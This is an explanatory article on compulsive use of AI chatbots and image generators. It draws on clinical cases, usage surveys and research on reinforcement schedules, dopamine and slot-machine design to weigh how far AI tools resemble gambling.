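# Compulsive use of AI tools and the role of unpredictable rewards

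## What counts as compulsive use of AI, and how many people use it heavily?

Compulsive use of AI tools is use that a person struggles to control and continues despite harm to sleep, work, money or relationships. Most research concerns chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language. The term can also cover tools that make pictures or write software. A common explanation is that these tools reward people unpredictably, as slot machines do. Researchers disagree about whether the behaviour is an addiction, and no diagnostic manual lists it.

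*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-twenties, whom it calls Hailey, with an anxiety disorder and depression, both fairly well managed. She had finished university without AI. In the summer of 2024, her boss recommended ChatGPT for emails to customers. Over the next two years, she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, asking whether a draft sounded aggressive, changing it, and asking again. She also uploaded text conversations with a man she was dating and asked whether he was losing interest. While waiting to hear from graduate schools, she asked ChatGPT to predict whether she would get in. The predictions increased her distress, and she knew they weren't helping, but she had a hard time stopping. She brought this up herself in therapy, saying, "I'm worried I'm becoming dependent on ChatGPT."

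Hailey's case is mild. In calmer periods she could go days without ChatGPT, and she kept up her friendships and daily functioning. Armstrong relied on clinical observation and what Hailey said, and used no standardised measure, so the report cannot show that ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence.

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) retells a case from the clinical literature in which harm is easier to see. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of an idol he admired. He ended up with five virtual lovers, all versions of her, and spent around two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two sisterly characters and ruled out love as a subject. He gradually improved over the next ten days. Unlike Hailey, who lost control but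 suffered little outward damage, he changed course fairly quickly once he had a plan.

### Frequent use, habit, reliance and compulsion

People often run together four things that Hailey's case helps to separate, because she did all of them.

One woman used ChatGPT several times a day when she was applying to graduate school or going through a breakup. This is frequent use, a term that describes only how often someone uses the tool. Researchers also use the term "heavy use" for use that is high in time or frequency, whether or not it is compulsive or harmful. They have no shared threshold for it, so a figure for "heavy users" means little without the study's cutoff.

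She also reached for ChatGPT without thinking about it. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. Most habits are harmless, and many stop once a person decides to do something else.

Hailey also had ChatGPT break long professional texts into shorter pieces, mainly to save time. Someone who relies on a tool this way would be slower without it, as an accountant would be without a spreadsheet, but this is not a sign of a disorder.

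By contrast, she kept asking for admissions predictions after she had concluded that they made her feel worse, and she struggled to stop. Those two facts make this use look compulsive, and neither would show up in a count of her messages.

In practice, the boundary between convenience and need can shift gradually, as it did for Hailey, who came to believe she needed AI summaries. At first she might ask for a summary of a chapter because she was "feeling lazy", but over time she felt less able to read long texts on her own, which gave her another reason to ask. When her therapist asked whether she had lost competence or confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence.

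Researchers do not use consistent terms for these distinctions. "Problematic use" is a broad label, not a diagnosis, for use with negative consequences, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Vasiliu places problematic use at the base of a pyramid, with dependence above it and addiction at the top. Dependence here means frequent use and a felt need for the chatbot, but not necessarily a loss of control. Other researchers define dependence differently. The 2026 scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found studies that treat AI dependency as a behavioural addiction, and one that uses "technological dependence" for intensive use of tools that people need for daily tasks. A reported rate of "AI dependence" could therefore describe people with serious problems or people who use a tool heavily.

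### What a behavioural addiction is

A behavioural addiction is a disorder with the main features of drug addiction but centred on an activity, such as gambling. Many researchers describe those features with six components from the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, summarise them, and each has a possible counterpart in AI use:

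- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts. A student spends a lecture planning the next scene of a chatbot roleplay.
- Mood modification: the person uses the activity to change how they feel. Hailey asked ChatGPT about a message and felt more confident for a short while.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of the activity to get the same effect. Half an hour with a chatbot character once settled someone for the night, and now it takes three hours.
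- Withdrawal: cutting back brings on bad feelings. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users described grief, anger and distress, though people who feel they have lost a partner might react in the same way without being addicted.
- Conflict: the activity interferes with the rest of life. The man with five virtual lovers slept badly and his work suffered.
- Relapse: attempts to cut down fail. Someone deletes an app on Sunday and has it back by Wednesday.

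Conflict and relapse are better signs of compulsive use than salience and mood modification, because they correspond to the harm and loss of control in its definition. A person in the first month of learning to program with AI may think about little else (salience) and feel wonderful while doing it (mood modification) without having a problem.

Psychiatrists use two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Vasiliu reports that both recognise gambling disorder. The ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which has three core features: impaired control over video gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continuation despite negative consequences. The pattern typically lasts 12 months. The DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

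The provisional American criteria for gaming matter here because researchers borrow them. Shen and colleagues list nine:

- preoccupation with gaming
- withdrawal symptoms
- tolerance
- loss of control
- loss of other interests
- continued excessive gaming despite knowing the problems
- deceiving others about the amount
- gaming to escape
- functional loss, meaning damage to areas of life such as work or relationships

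A person must meet at least five within 12 months.

Neither manual contains a disorder of AI use. Some researchers apply the American criteria for behavioural addictions to generative AI, and others adapt definitions from problematic internet, social media and gaming use. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, on what happens when people lose an AI service they depend on, suggests that compulsive AI use could share features with substance and internet addictions, such as preoccupation, tolerance and continued use despite harm. In such studies, an "addicted" participant is usually someone who scored above a cut-off on an adapted questionnaire.

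### Reinforcement, and the activities in question

Reinforcement occurs when a consequence makes the behaviour before it more likely. In positive reinforcement, the behaviour brings something the person wants, such as a striking picture. In negative reinforcement, it removes something unpleasant, as when an answer from ChatGPT eased Hailey's doubts about an email. Armstrong thinks negative reinforcement drove much of her use, and notes that friends would eventually have tired of reassuring her, while ChatGPT was always available.

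Each activity brings different results. General chatbots return answers and reassurance, and image generators return pictures of uneven quality. Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or roleplay, offer conversation and affection. Coding agents, which write, run and revise software from instructions in ordinary language, may produce a working program or a new error. The rewards of the other two activities come largely from other people. Promoting AI can bring attention and approval, and trying to earn money with it can bring a sale. The comparison with slot machines depends on how unpredictable these rewards are and how quickly they arrive, so it may fit some of the six activities much better than others.

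### How many people use chatbots, and how often

The best recent figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew found that 49% use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Daily users make up 24% of adults: 8% use chatbots about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% "almost constantly". The last group, roughly one chatbot user in twelve, is the survey's closest measure of very heavy use.

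Much of this use is practical. Searching for information is the most common purpose, reported by 42% of adults, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use by 31% of people aged 18 to 29, 34% of those aged 30 to 49, 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those 65 and older. This pattern is consistent with practical use, since the youngest group would probably be clearly ahead if daily use were mainly young people seeking entertainment or company. Some of the 4% who use chatbots almost constantly presumably just keep one open at work.

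Teenagers are more likely than adults to use chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% use them and about three in ten use them every day. Heavy use is similarly common in both age groups. 16% of teenagers use chatbots several times a day or almost constantly, according to Pew figures in EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*, and the share among adults is also 16%.

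Data on time spent using AI are harder to find. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before spent about an hour on it, a small part of the roughly eight hours a typical teenager spends on screen entertainment each day. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". When asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. The Institute suggests that young people may see AI as a tool and so not expect to love it, or may feel ambivalent about using it. The survey does not establish which explanation is right, but its results do not suggest that young people in general find chatbots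 irresistible.

Daily use varies widely between countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Almost 40% in Brazil use AI daily, as do about 35% in Japan and Italy. The figure was 20% in the United States, Britain and Canada, well below Pew's numbers for young Americans. The surveys differ in ages, samples and questions, so daily use among young Americans is probably somewhere between a fifth and a third.

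### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary much more, because each survey counts something different. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counts anyone who used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, from romantic chat to amusement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, questioned 2,028 UK adults before a trial of chatbots that differed in warmth. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives the share of American teenagers who had ever tried one.

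| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven purposes, including amusement | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
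| Gault, on Gallup's survey | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% |

Estimates for adults differ less when they count only narrow or regular use. Of the 27% of adult internet users who met the Elon survey's broad definition, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves and only 20% had turned to it when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. In the British study, 33% had sought company or support from AI at some point in the year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to products specifically for companionship. People who sign up for a month of conversations with a chatbot may also be keener on AI than others, which would push these numbers up. Together, the surveys suggest that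 around one adult in twenty uses AI for company in a narrow or regular sense, and that many more have tried it. Estimates for teenagers still vary widely, and even the survey behind the 72% figure found that only about one in three had used companions for social interaction or relationships.

All of these figures measure use rather than compulsion. They would count the man with five virtual lovers as a daily user, along with someone who checks a recipe every evening. The Elon researchers came closest to measuring attachment. Among the people they classed as companion users, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", which works out to between 6% and 7% of adult internet users. A fifth of the same group had asked an AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way. Neither finding shows that these people have tried to cut down and failed, and estimates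 of how many people have done so depend on the disputed questionnaires for AI addiction.

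## Why do unpredictable rewards make behaviour hard to stop?

The comparison between AI tools and slot machines rests on laboratory work with animals. Around 1930, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was giving rats a food pellet each time they pressed a bar. When he began to run out of pellets, which he made himself, he rewarded only the first press after each minute had passed. The rats pressed more than before. Ferster and Skinner (1957) followed this up in *Schedules of Reinforcement* with more than 70,000 recorded hours of behaviour, mostly from pigeons pecking at a disc for food.

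A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that sets which responses earn a reward. Ratio schedules reward a response after a certain number of responses, while interval schedules reward the first response after a certain time. Either kind can be fixed or variable, which gives four basic schedules.

| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical pattern | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth response, such as every tenth | A fast run, then a pause after the reward | A café card that makes every tenth coffee free |
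| Variable ratio | A response after an unpredictable number of others | Fast and steady, with little pausing | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause, then faster and faster responses as the time approaches | Checking for post that comes at noon |
| Variable interval | The first response after an unpredictable time | Moderate and steady | Checking for a message that could come at any moment |

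On a ratio schedule, working faster brings more rewards, and pigeons on ratio schedules usually peck faster than pigeons that get food equally often on interval schedules. Popular accounts often blur the difference between the two. *Internet Addiction*, a 2012 summary of research, applies the variable-ratio label to almost everything people do online, including email and texting. But email arrives whether or not anyone checks for it, and checking a hundred times an hour brings no more of it than checking ten times, so it is much closer to a variable-interval schedule.

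A slot machine also differs slightly from the laboratory version. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that a variable-ratio schedule works through a prepared list of rewarded and unrewarded responses, whereas a random-ratio schedule gives every response the same chance of reward. After a long losing run on a prepared list, a win may be getting closer, but slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, so the chance of winning stays the same on every play.

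### When the rewards stop

Psychologists test how persistent a behaviour is by ending the rewards, a procedure called extinction, and measuring how long the behaviour continues. Animals that were rewarded only some of the time usually keep going longer than animals that were rewarded every time. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, describes this partial-reinforcement effect as ubiquitous across many species and conditions.

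One explanation is that the animal has learned to keep responding after a failure. A pigeon on a partial schedule has often gone unrewarded, pecked again and got food, whereas a pigeon that always got food has never had that experience. Another explanation, given in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, is that partial reinforcement makes extinction hard to distinguish from training.

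When rewards are unpredictable, it is hard to tell whether they have ended. If each try has a 20% chance of a reward, the chance that ten tries in a row all miss is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Over 300 tries, a player should expect about six separate runs of ten or more misses, so ten misses in a row are poor evidence that the rewards have ended. If every earlier try had been rewarded, a single miss would be a strong sign that something had changed.

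Pisklak and colleagues used these same odds in an experiment on people. They gave 296 psychology students a simplified slot machine on a computer. Each play cost 5 cents and had a one-in-five chance of paying 40 cents, so players gained 3 cents a play on average. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Many of the 178 students who got that far played more than 100 further times, losing money they had already earned. Mistaking the change for an ordinary losing streak can't fully explain this, since the chance of 100 straight losses at the old odds is about one in five billion. Some students may have assumed that the program would start paying again. The other 118 students had left before the wins stopped, while playing was still profitable, which shows that unpredictable rewards don't always keep people playing. The experiment had no group that won every time, so it can't show how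 much of the persistence came from unpredictability.

In 1988, the psychologist John Nevin objected to the usual reading of the partial-reinforcement effect. His theory of behavioural momentum compares behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and rate of reward as its mass, so behaviour that has been rewarded more often should be harder to slow down. This prediction seems to contradict the partial-reinforcement effect, but Nevin argued that much of the contradiction comes from how researchers measure persistence.

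Suppose one pigeon has been getting food for some of its pecks and another for every peck. When the food stops (extinction), the first is pecking 100 times a minute and the second 30, because the second spent much of its time eating. An hour later, the first has slowed to 40 pecks a minute and the second to 15. The first still pecks faster and will make more pecks in total, but its rate has fallen by 60%, compared with 50% for the second. Relative to its starting rate, the pigeon that got food for every peck has slowed less. The comparison is also unfair because extinction is a bigger change for a pigeon that was used to food every time.

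Later evidence gives Nevin some support. *Affective–associative two-process theory* discusses an experiment by the psychologist Frode Svartdal in which the effect reversed when the same subjects worked on both an 80% and a 40% schedule. Human tests of momentum are often very small. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes one in which students clicked for points they could exchange for money. The researchers used data from three students, two of whom persisted longer in the condition with more points.

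The objection matters for compulsive use because gambling machines still pay out as often as before when a person tries to quit. The partial-reinforcement effect concerns behaviour after rewards have ended, known as extinction, so it explains why people keep playing through a losing streak better than why they come back after deciding to stop. On Nevin's account, the total reward in a setting also matters, including rewards that don't depend on the behaviour. For a gambler, this could include the company and free drinks at a casino as well as the wins.

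### Surprise and the learning rule

A simple equation describes how an animal or a person might learn what to expect:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the expected reward, r is the reward that arrives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, or the surprise. The rule moves V a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. It is a basic form of a rule Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972.

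If the learning rate is 0.1 and a reward of 1 comes every time, the expectation starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after the first reward and 0.19 after the second, and reaches about 0.96 after thirty. The next reward exceeds the expectation by only about 0.04, and this surprise soon falls to almost nothing.

If the same reward comes on only 20% of tries, V settles near 0.2. A win is then a surprise of +0.8 and raises V to 0.28, while a miss is a surprise of −0.2 and lowers it to 0.18. Even after a thousand tries, a win is still a surprise of about +0.8, because knowing the odds doesn't let the player predict the next result.

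People who use this rule to explain addiction often leave out the misses. If one try in five wins, the win contributes +0.8 and the four misses contribute −0.2 each, so the surprises cancel out and V stays around 0.2. The rule can explain why a win remains exciting, but on its own it doesn't explain why someone would gamble more and more, or prefer the gamble to a sure reward of 0.3.

Drugs could break this balance. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs act directly on the brain's dopamine system, producing something like a positive surprise at every dose, even when the user knows what to expect. Learning can't cancel this surprise, so the value of the drug keeps rising. Zack, St. George and Clark (2020), in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*, argue that uncertain rewards could have a similar effect without a drug.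 For that to happen, something must make wins outweigh losses.

### What dopamine neurons do

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and the prediction error in the equation closely matches some recordings of the cells that release it. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these cells in monkeys that received fruit juice. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* summarises the pattern: the cells fire more when a reward is better than expected, fire less when it is worse, and do not respond when it is fully expected. If a light always comes before the juice, the cells start to fire when the light appears instead of when the juice arrives.

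This finding is among the most influential in neuroscience, but it remains controversial (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Dopamine also seems to have a role in learning unrelated to reward, according to recent theories described in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020). People who speak of a "dopamine hit" treat dopamine as a dose of pleasure, which fits neither account.

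In a 2003 experiment, Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz looked for a dopamine response to uncertainty itself. Monkeys saw pictures that signalled a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of juice. When the result was uncertain, the dopamine cells fired more and more during the wait. The rise was steepest at 50%, where a yes-or-no reward is most uncertain, and it was also greater when the size of the reward varied more. The researchers suggested that this activity could reinforce gambling, in addition to the bursts after wins. On a slot machine, the wait corresponds to the few seconds when the reels spin.

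This experiment is central to Zack and colleagues' argument, but they also report results that complicate it. Dopamine rose similarly in rats running through a maze towards food, and the rise did not fade as they learned the task, which suggests that it may track how close a reward is. A later study with the same maze did find a component of the dopamine response that grew with uncertainty. In patients with Parkinson's disease who were told they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving their medication, a placebo reliably released dopamine only at 75%. Fiorillo's monkeys also licked the juice spout most eagerly when juice was most likely, so although their dopamine cells responded to uncertainty, their behaviour gave no sign that they preferred it.

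Evidence from people is more limited. David Zald and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers during a simple task that paid money. In one condition, the volunteers won on every fourth try. In another, they won equally often but could not predict when. Only the unpredictable wins raised dopamine release measurably above its level during a baseline task. The scans took too long to show whether the dopamine came during the wait or after the wins.

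The strongest evidence for a lasting effect comes from rats. Fiona Zeeb and colleagues trained rats to poke their noses into a hole for saccharin, which came after a fixed number of pokes for some rats and a variable number for others. The rats on the variable schedule later made riskier choices in a gambling task and moved around more after a dose of amphetamine, a common sign of a more reactive dopamine system. In a related experiment, rats trained on a similar variable schedule released more dopamine after amphetamine and worked harder to get the drug. Because the groups differed in their schedules, these experiments support a causal effect of unpredictability. People with gambling disorder also release more dopamine than others after amphetamine, but they may have done so before they ever gambled.

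Zack and colleagues propose that repeated unpredictable rewards raise the background level of dopamine, which makes it harder for the brain to register the dips after losses. In the equation, wins would still count for +0.8 but misses would count for less than the full −0.2, so V would climb above its true value. Zack and colleagues say their evidence is largely indirect.

### Wanting without liking

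The equation has only one number for the value of a reward, but people can be strongly drawn to something they no longer enjoy much. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) separates wanting, the drive to seek a reward, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1989 that dopamine produces wanting but not liking, and in 1993 they built their theory of addiction on that idea.

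The idea came from an experiment with a result that Berridge and colleagues did not expect. They destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats no longer ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when a sweet solution reached their mouths, much as normal rats and human babies do. If dopamine caused pleasure, the licking should have stopped. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

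In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated and intermittent use of a drug makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to anything they associate with it. This sensitisation can last for months or years after the person stops. Seeing a familiar street or a syringe then sets off a burst of wanting, even in someone who wants to quit and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug. The theory explains why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have gone, which was hard to explain with older theories. In one case, cocaine users kept choosing a very low dose over salt water while insisting that both were worthless.

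Robinson and Berridge limit their theory to vulnerable people. Genes, sex, stress and past trauma affect how easily a person becomes sensitised. Of those who try heroin, 25–40% become addicted, and many people who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

It is much less clear that the theory applies to everyday digital products. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, measured wanting by how willing people were to exert effort for time on an app. In their first experiment, 95 people wanted the short-video app TikTok about as much as the streaming service Netflix, but liked it less. In their second, 122 people who reported being addicted to TikTok wanted it no more than 113 who did not report addiction. The gap between wanting and liking came from lower liking, whereas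 the theory predicts higher wanting. The evidence that wanting did not differ was weak in both comparisons, so the study challenges the theory's extension to social media but does not settle whether it applies.

### How gambling machines use near misses

Modern slot machines add several features to the basic schedule, including near misses, which are losing outcomes that look close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would pay. A basketball player can learn something useful from a shot that hits the rim. On a slot machine, a random number generator has already fixed the result when the reels begin to spin, so two cherries don't help predict the next play. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses nonetheless reward people for continuing.

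Two experiments are the usual evidence that he was right. In 2001, J. I. Kassinove and M. L. Schare gave different groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed all wins and near misses. The 15% group then played an average of 5.9 more times, the 30% group 10.3 and the 45% group 6.7. In 2003, Denis Côté and colleagues had people play 48 rounds with 9 wins and 12 near misses, then stopped the wins. Those who still saw near misses played longer than those who didn't.

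Pisklak and colleagues found serious problems with both experiments. Kassinove and Schare's results varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the peak at 30%. Kassinove and Schare also tested persistence after removing the near misses, which makes it odd to credit near misses for the difference. In Côté's experiment, every win came right after a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75% chance (9 out of 12) of winning the next round, which is not true of real machines.

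In Pisklak and colleagues' own tests, near misses made no clear difference. Eight pigeons pecked an average of 613 times in extinction with near misses and 784 times with a comparison pattern in which the matching symbols came last. In a second version with slightly different displays, other pigeons averaged 678 and 573 pecks, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and near misses had no significant effect on the 178 students either. In a further experiment, pigeons learned that a coloured disc reliably meant food and pecked at it eagerly, but showing them the disc more often in extinction did not keep them working longer. This weakens the case for near misses, but also the case against them, because a test in which such an obvious signal of food has no effect may be unable to detect an effect of near misses.

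Other measures give more positive results. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports a series of online replications in which near misses made people more motivated to continue, sped up their play and raised their next bet, compared with ordinary losses. Participants also rated near misses as more pleasant than ordinary losses, whereas earlier work had found that they felt worse. A preregistered replication with scratch cards, listed in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, found that near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought.

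Near misses therefore seem to make people want to continue and can change their next bet, but the evidence that they prolong gambling is poor. The belief that they do is still common. For example, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, from 2026, repeats the 30% result as an established finding.

### Losses disguised as wins, and speed

The evidence is better for losses disguised as wins, which are bets that return less than they cost but the machine presents as wins. They occur on machines that take many small bets at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets back 15 cents. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win.

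Myles, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation*, showed 940 people one of two short videos of a slot machine. Both videos contained two real wins, and one also contained three losses disguised as wins. People who saw the disguised losses estimated that the player had won more than the bet 3.02 times on average, compared with 2.14 for the others. The effect was moderate and also appeared among people at high risk of gambling problems, so experience does not seem to protect against it.

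Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity in 32 people and found that disguised losses also produced a more reward-like electrical response than clear losses (*Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential*). When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sounds with negative ones, players reacted to disguised losses more as they would to clear losses (*Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*).

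The learning rule shows why presenting losses as wins could matter. Suppose a machine pays more than the bet on 10% of spins and presents a loss as a win on another 15%. A player who counts both as wins will learn to expect a win on about 25% of spins. The player has learned correctly from the signals, but they overstate how often the player makes money. However, Myles's participants only watched a video, and the experiment doesn't show how much longer such a mistake keeps people playing.

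Faster play strengthens these effects. Zack and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which experienced gamblers played a real slot machine at 10.5 to 16.6 spins a minute, roughly 300 to 500 in half an hour. Someone who enters a weekly lottery would need six to ten years to place as many bets. *The irrelevancy of game-type in the acquisition, development, and maintenance of problem gambling* argues that the frequency of bets matters more than the type of game, because a lottery could run as fast as a slot machine. Gamblers also lose money faster when they play faster, because the average bet loses. People with gambling disorder tend to play more quickly than others, though this could be a result of the disorder as well as a cause.

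### Is unpredictability enough?

In *Engineered highs* (2023), Luke Clark, who directs the Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, and Martin Zack argue that the variability and frequency of rewards may be prerequisites for behavioural addiction. A product can vary whether a reward comes, when it arrives, its size and its kind, or several of these at once. Clark and Zack find similar features in video games, online shopping, social media and pornography, where endless feeds and personal recommendations add new kinds of variability. They also stress how soon the uncertainty ends and how often the person can repeat the experience.

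In an experiment by Luxi Shen and colleagues, people were more likely to repeat a task, such as running a lap of a track, for an uncertain reward of 3 or 5 points than for a certain 5 points, even though the certain reward was never worse. This happened only when they learned the result immediately after each round, which suggests that much of the attraction is in finding out what they got.

The popular claim that unpredictable rewards are addictive overlooks the difference between a prerequisite for addiction and a sufficient cause. Fishing, birdwatching and watching football all have unpredictable rewards, yet few people become addicted to them. Zack and colleagues acknowledge that much of daily life is uncertain without being addictive, and that only a minority of gamblers develop gambling disorder. Their emphasis on frequency helps explain why fishing and football are less addictive,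 since fishing is slow and matches are infrequent, but it doesn't explain why two people using identical gambling machines fare so differently.

The animal experiments cannot explain that either, because their design removes most of what varies between people. Pisklak and colleagues kept their pigeons at 80% of their normal weight, in a box with little to do except peck for food. A person in a casino can read the odds, can go home, and usually has other things to do. But a person can also lose a month's wages, which gives them a reason to keep playing that the pigeons lacked. Zack and colleagues suggest that large debts make gamblers chase large wins.

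Biology explains part of why some people are more prone to compulsive behaviour than others. Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour after they start taking drugs such as pramipexole, which imitate dopamine. The gambling machines are the same as before, so the change in these patients must come from the drug. People with psychotic disorders also have about four times the usual risk of problem gambling.

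Circumstances also matter. According to After Babel's *Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years*, about 6% of residents of the county around Las Vegas were compulsive gamblers by 1999, more than four times the national average, and recent arrivals were among the most likely to gamble often. Easy access probably raised the rate, though some gamblers may have moved there to gamble. Even so, most residents living near the casinos were not compulsive gamblers.

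Many of those who did seek help were not looking for excitement. A therapist there described patients who wanted to "feel numb" and lose track of everything, and one woman lost $200,000 over three years this way. For them, the machine's speed and unpredictability may have mattered mainly because they held attention and kept other thoughts out. Repeating a behaviour because it relieves discomfort is called negative reinforcement, and it does not depend on unpredictable rewards. Relief that comes every time can also bring a person back, as it did when ChatGPT eased Hailey's doubts about her emails.

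## Do chatbots and image generators reward people the way slot machines do?

Image generators resemble slot machines in that the same written request, or prompt, can produce a bad picture on one try and a good one on the next. Many of them are diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture that fits the prompt. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. *Naïve PAINE* (Kim, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compares this to playing the slots, because a user who dislikes the result will be tempted to try again.

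In one study, researchers gave several image generators the same 50 prompts, made 20 pictures for each, and scored the pictures with a program that predicts which ones people will prefer. The average score depended heavily on the prompt, and the spread around it also varied. Random starting noise that produced a good picture for one prompt was little help with another. Luck therefore matters on each try, but unlike slot machine players, users can improve their odds by rewriting the prompt.

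Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice usually gives two differently worded answers. But the reward is unpredictable, as in gambling, only if the answers vary in how much they are worth to the user. That is more likely with a joke or a roleplay scene than with a fact, since someone who asks for the capital of France will read "Paris" each time.

### Cost, speed and results that are almost right

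Every play on a slot machine costs money, and on average the player loses. With a subscription to an image generator, trying again mostly just takes time. Some services sell credits and deduct them for each attempt, which is closer to placing a bet. Even then, users can keep their best picture so far, so another try can't leave them with a worse one.

This makes some retrying sensible. If scores follow a bell curve, as Kim and colleagues assume, the better of two pictures will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above a typical one, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of twenty 1.87. The second try is well worth a few seconds, but the last ten of twenty add only a third of a standard deviation. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) describes a game in which players wrote prompts to match a target picture. Its designers didn't want players to resample "until getting lucky", so they gave them no control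 over the random noise, but they noted that resampling works well in practice. Retrying needs a psychological explanation only when someone continues long after the gains have shrunk.

A near miss from an image generator, such as a good portrait with six fingers on one hand, usually shows the user what to change. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative assistant rephrased 44.4% of the time in chat, compared with 33.1% in a searchable gallery. Rephrasing in the gallery meant that the results were irrelevant, while in chat it mostly meant that people had seen the output and wanted to adjust it, with requests such as "make it bluer". A basketball player can likewise use a missed shot to adjust the next one, whereas a near miss on a slot machine gives the player nothing to adjust. Someone who resubmits the same prompt unchanged, hoping for a better result,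 is closer to the gambler.

Chatbots may also have a counterpart to losses disguised as wins, since a wrong answer can look as polished as a right one. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, about 9% of answers were unacceptable, and users did not challenge nearly two-thirds of those. Some users may have noticed the error and moved on, so the study can't show how many thought the answer was good.

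Chat is usually slower than a slot machine, which experienced gamblers may play every four to six seconds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026) analysed more than four million ChatGPT replies from 2023 to 2025 and found a median wait of six seconds for the complete reply. The user then has to read it and write another message. Regenerating a picture with one click is closer to the pace of a slot machine, because the user can judge a picture at a glance.

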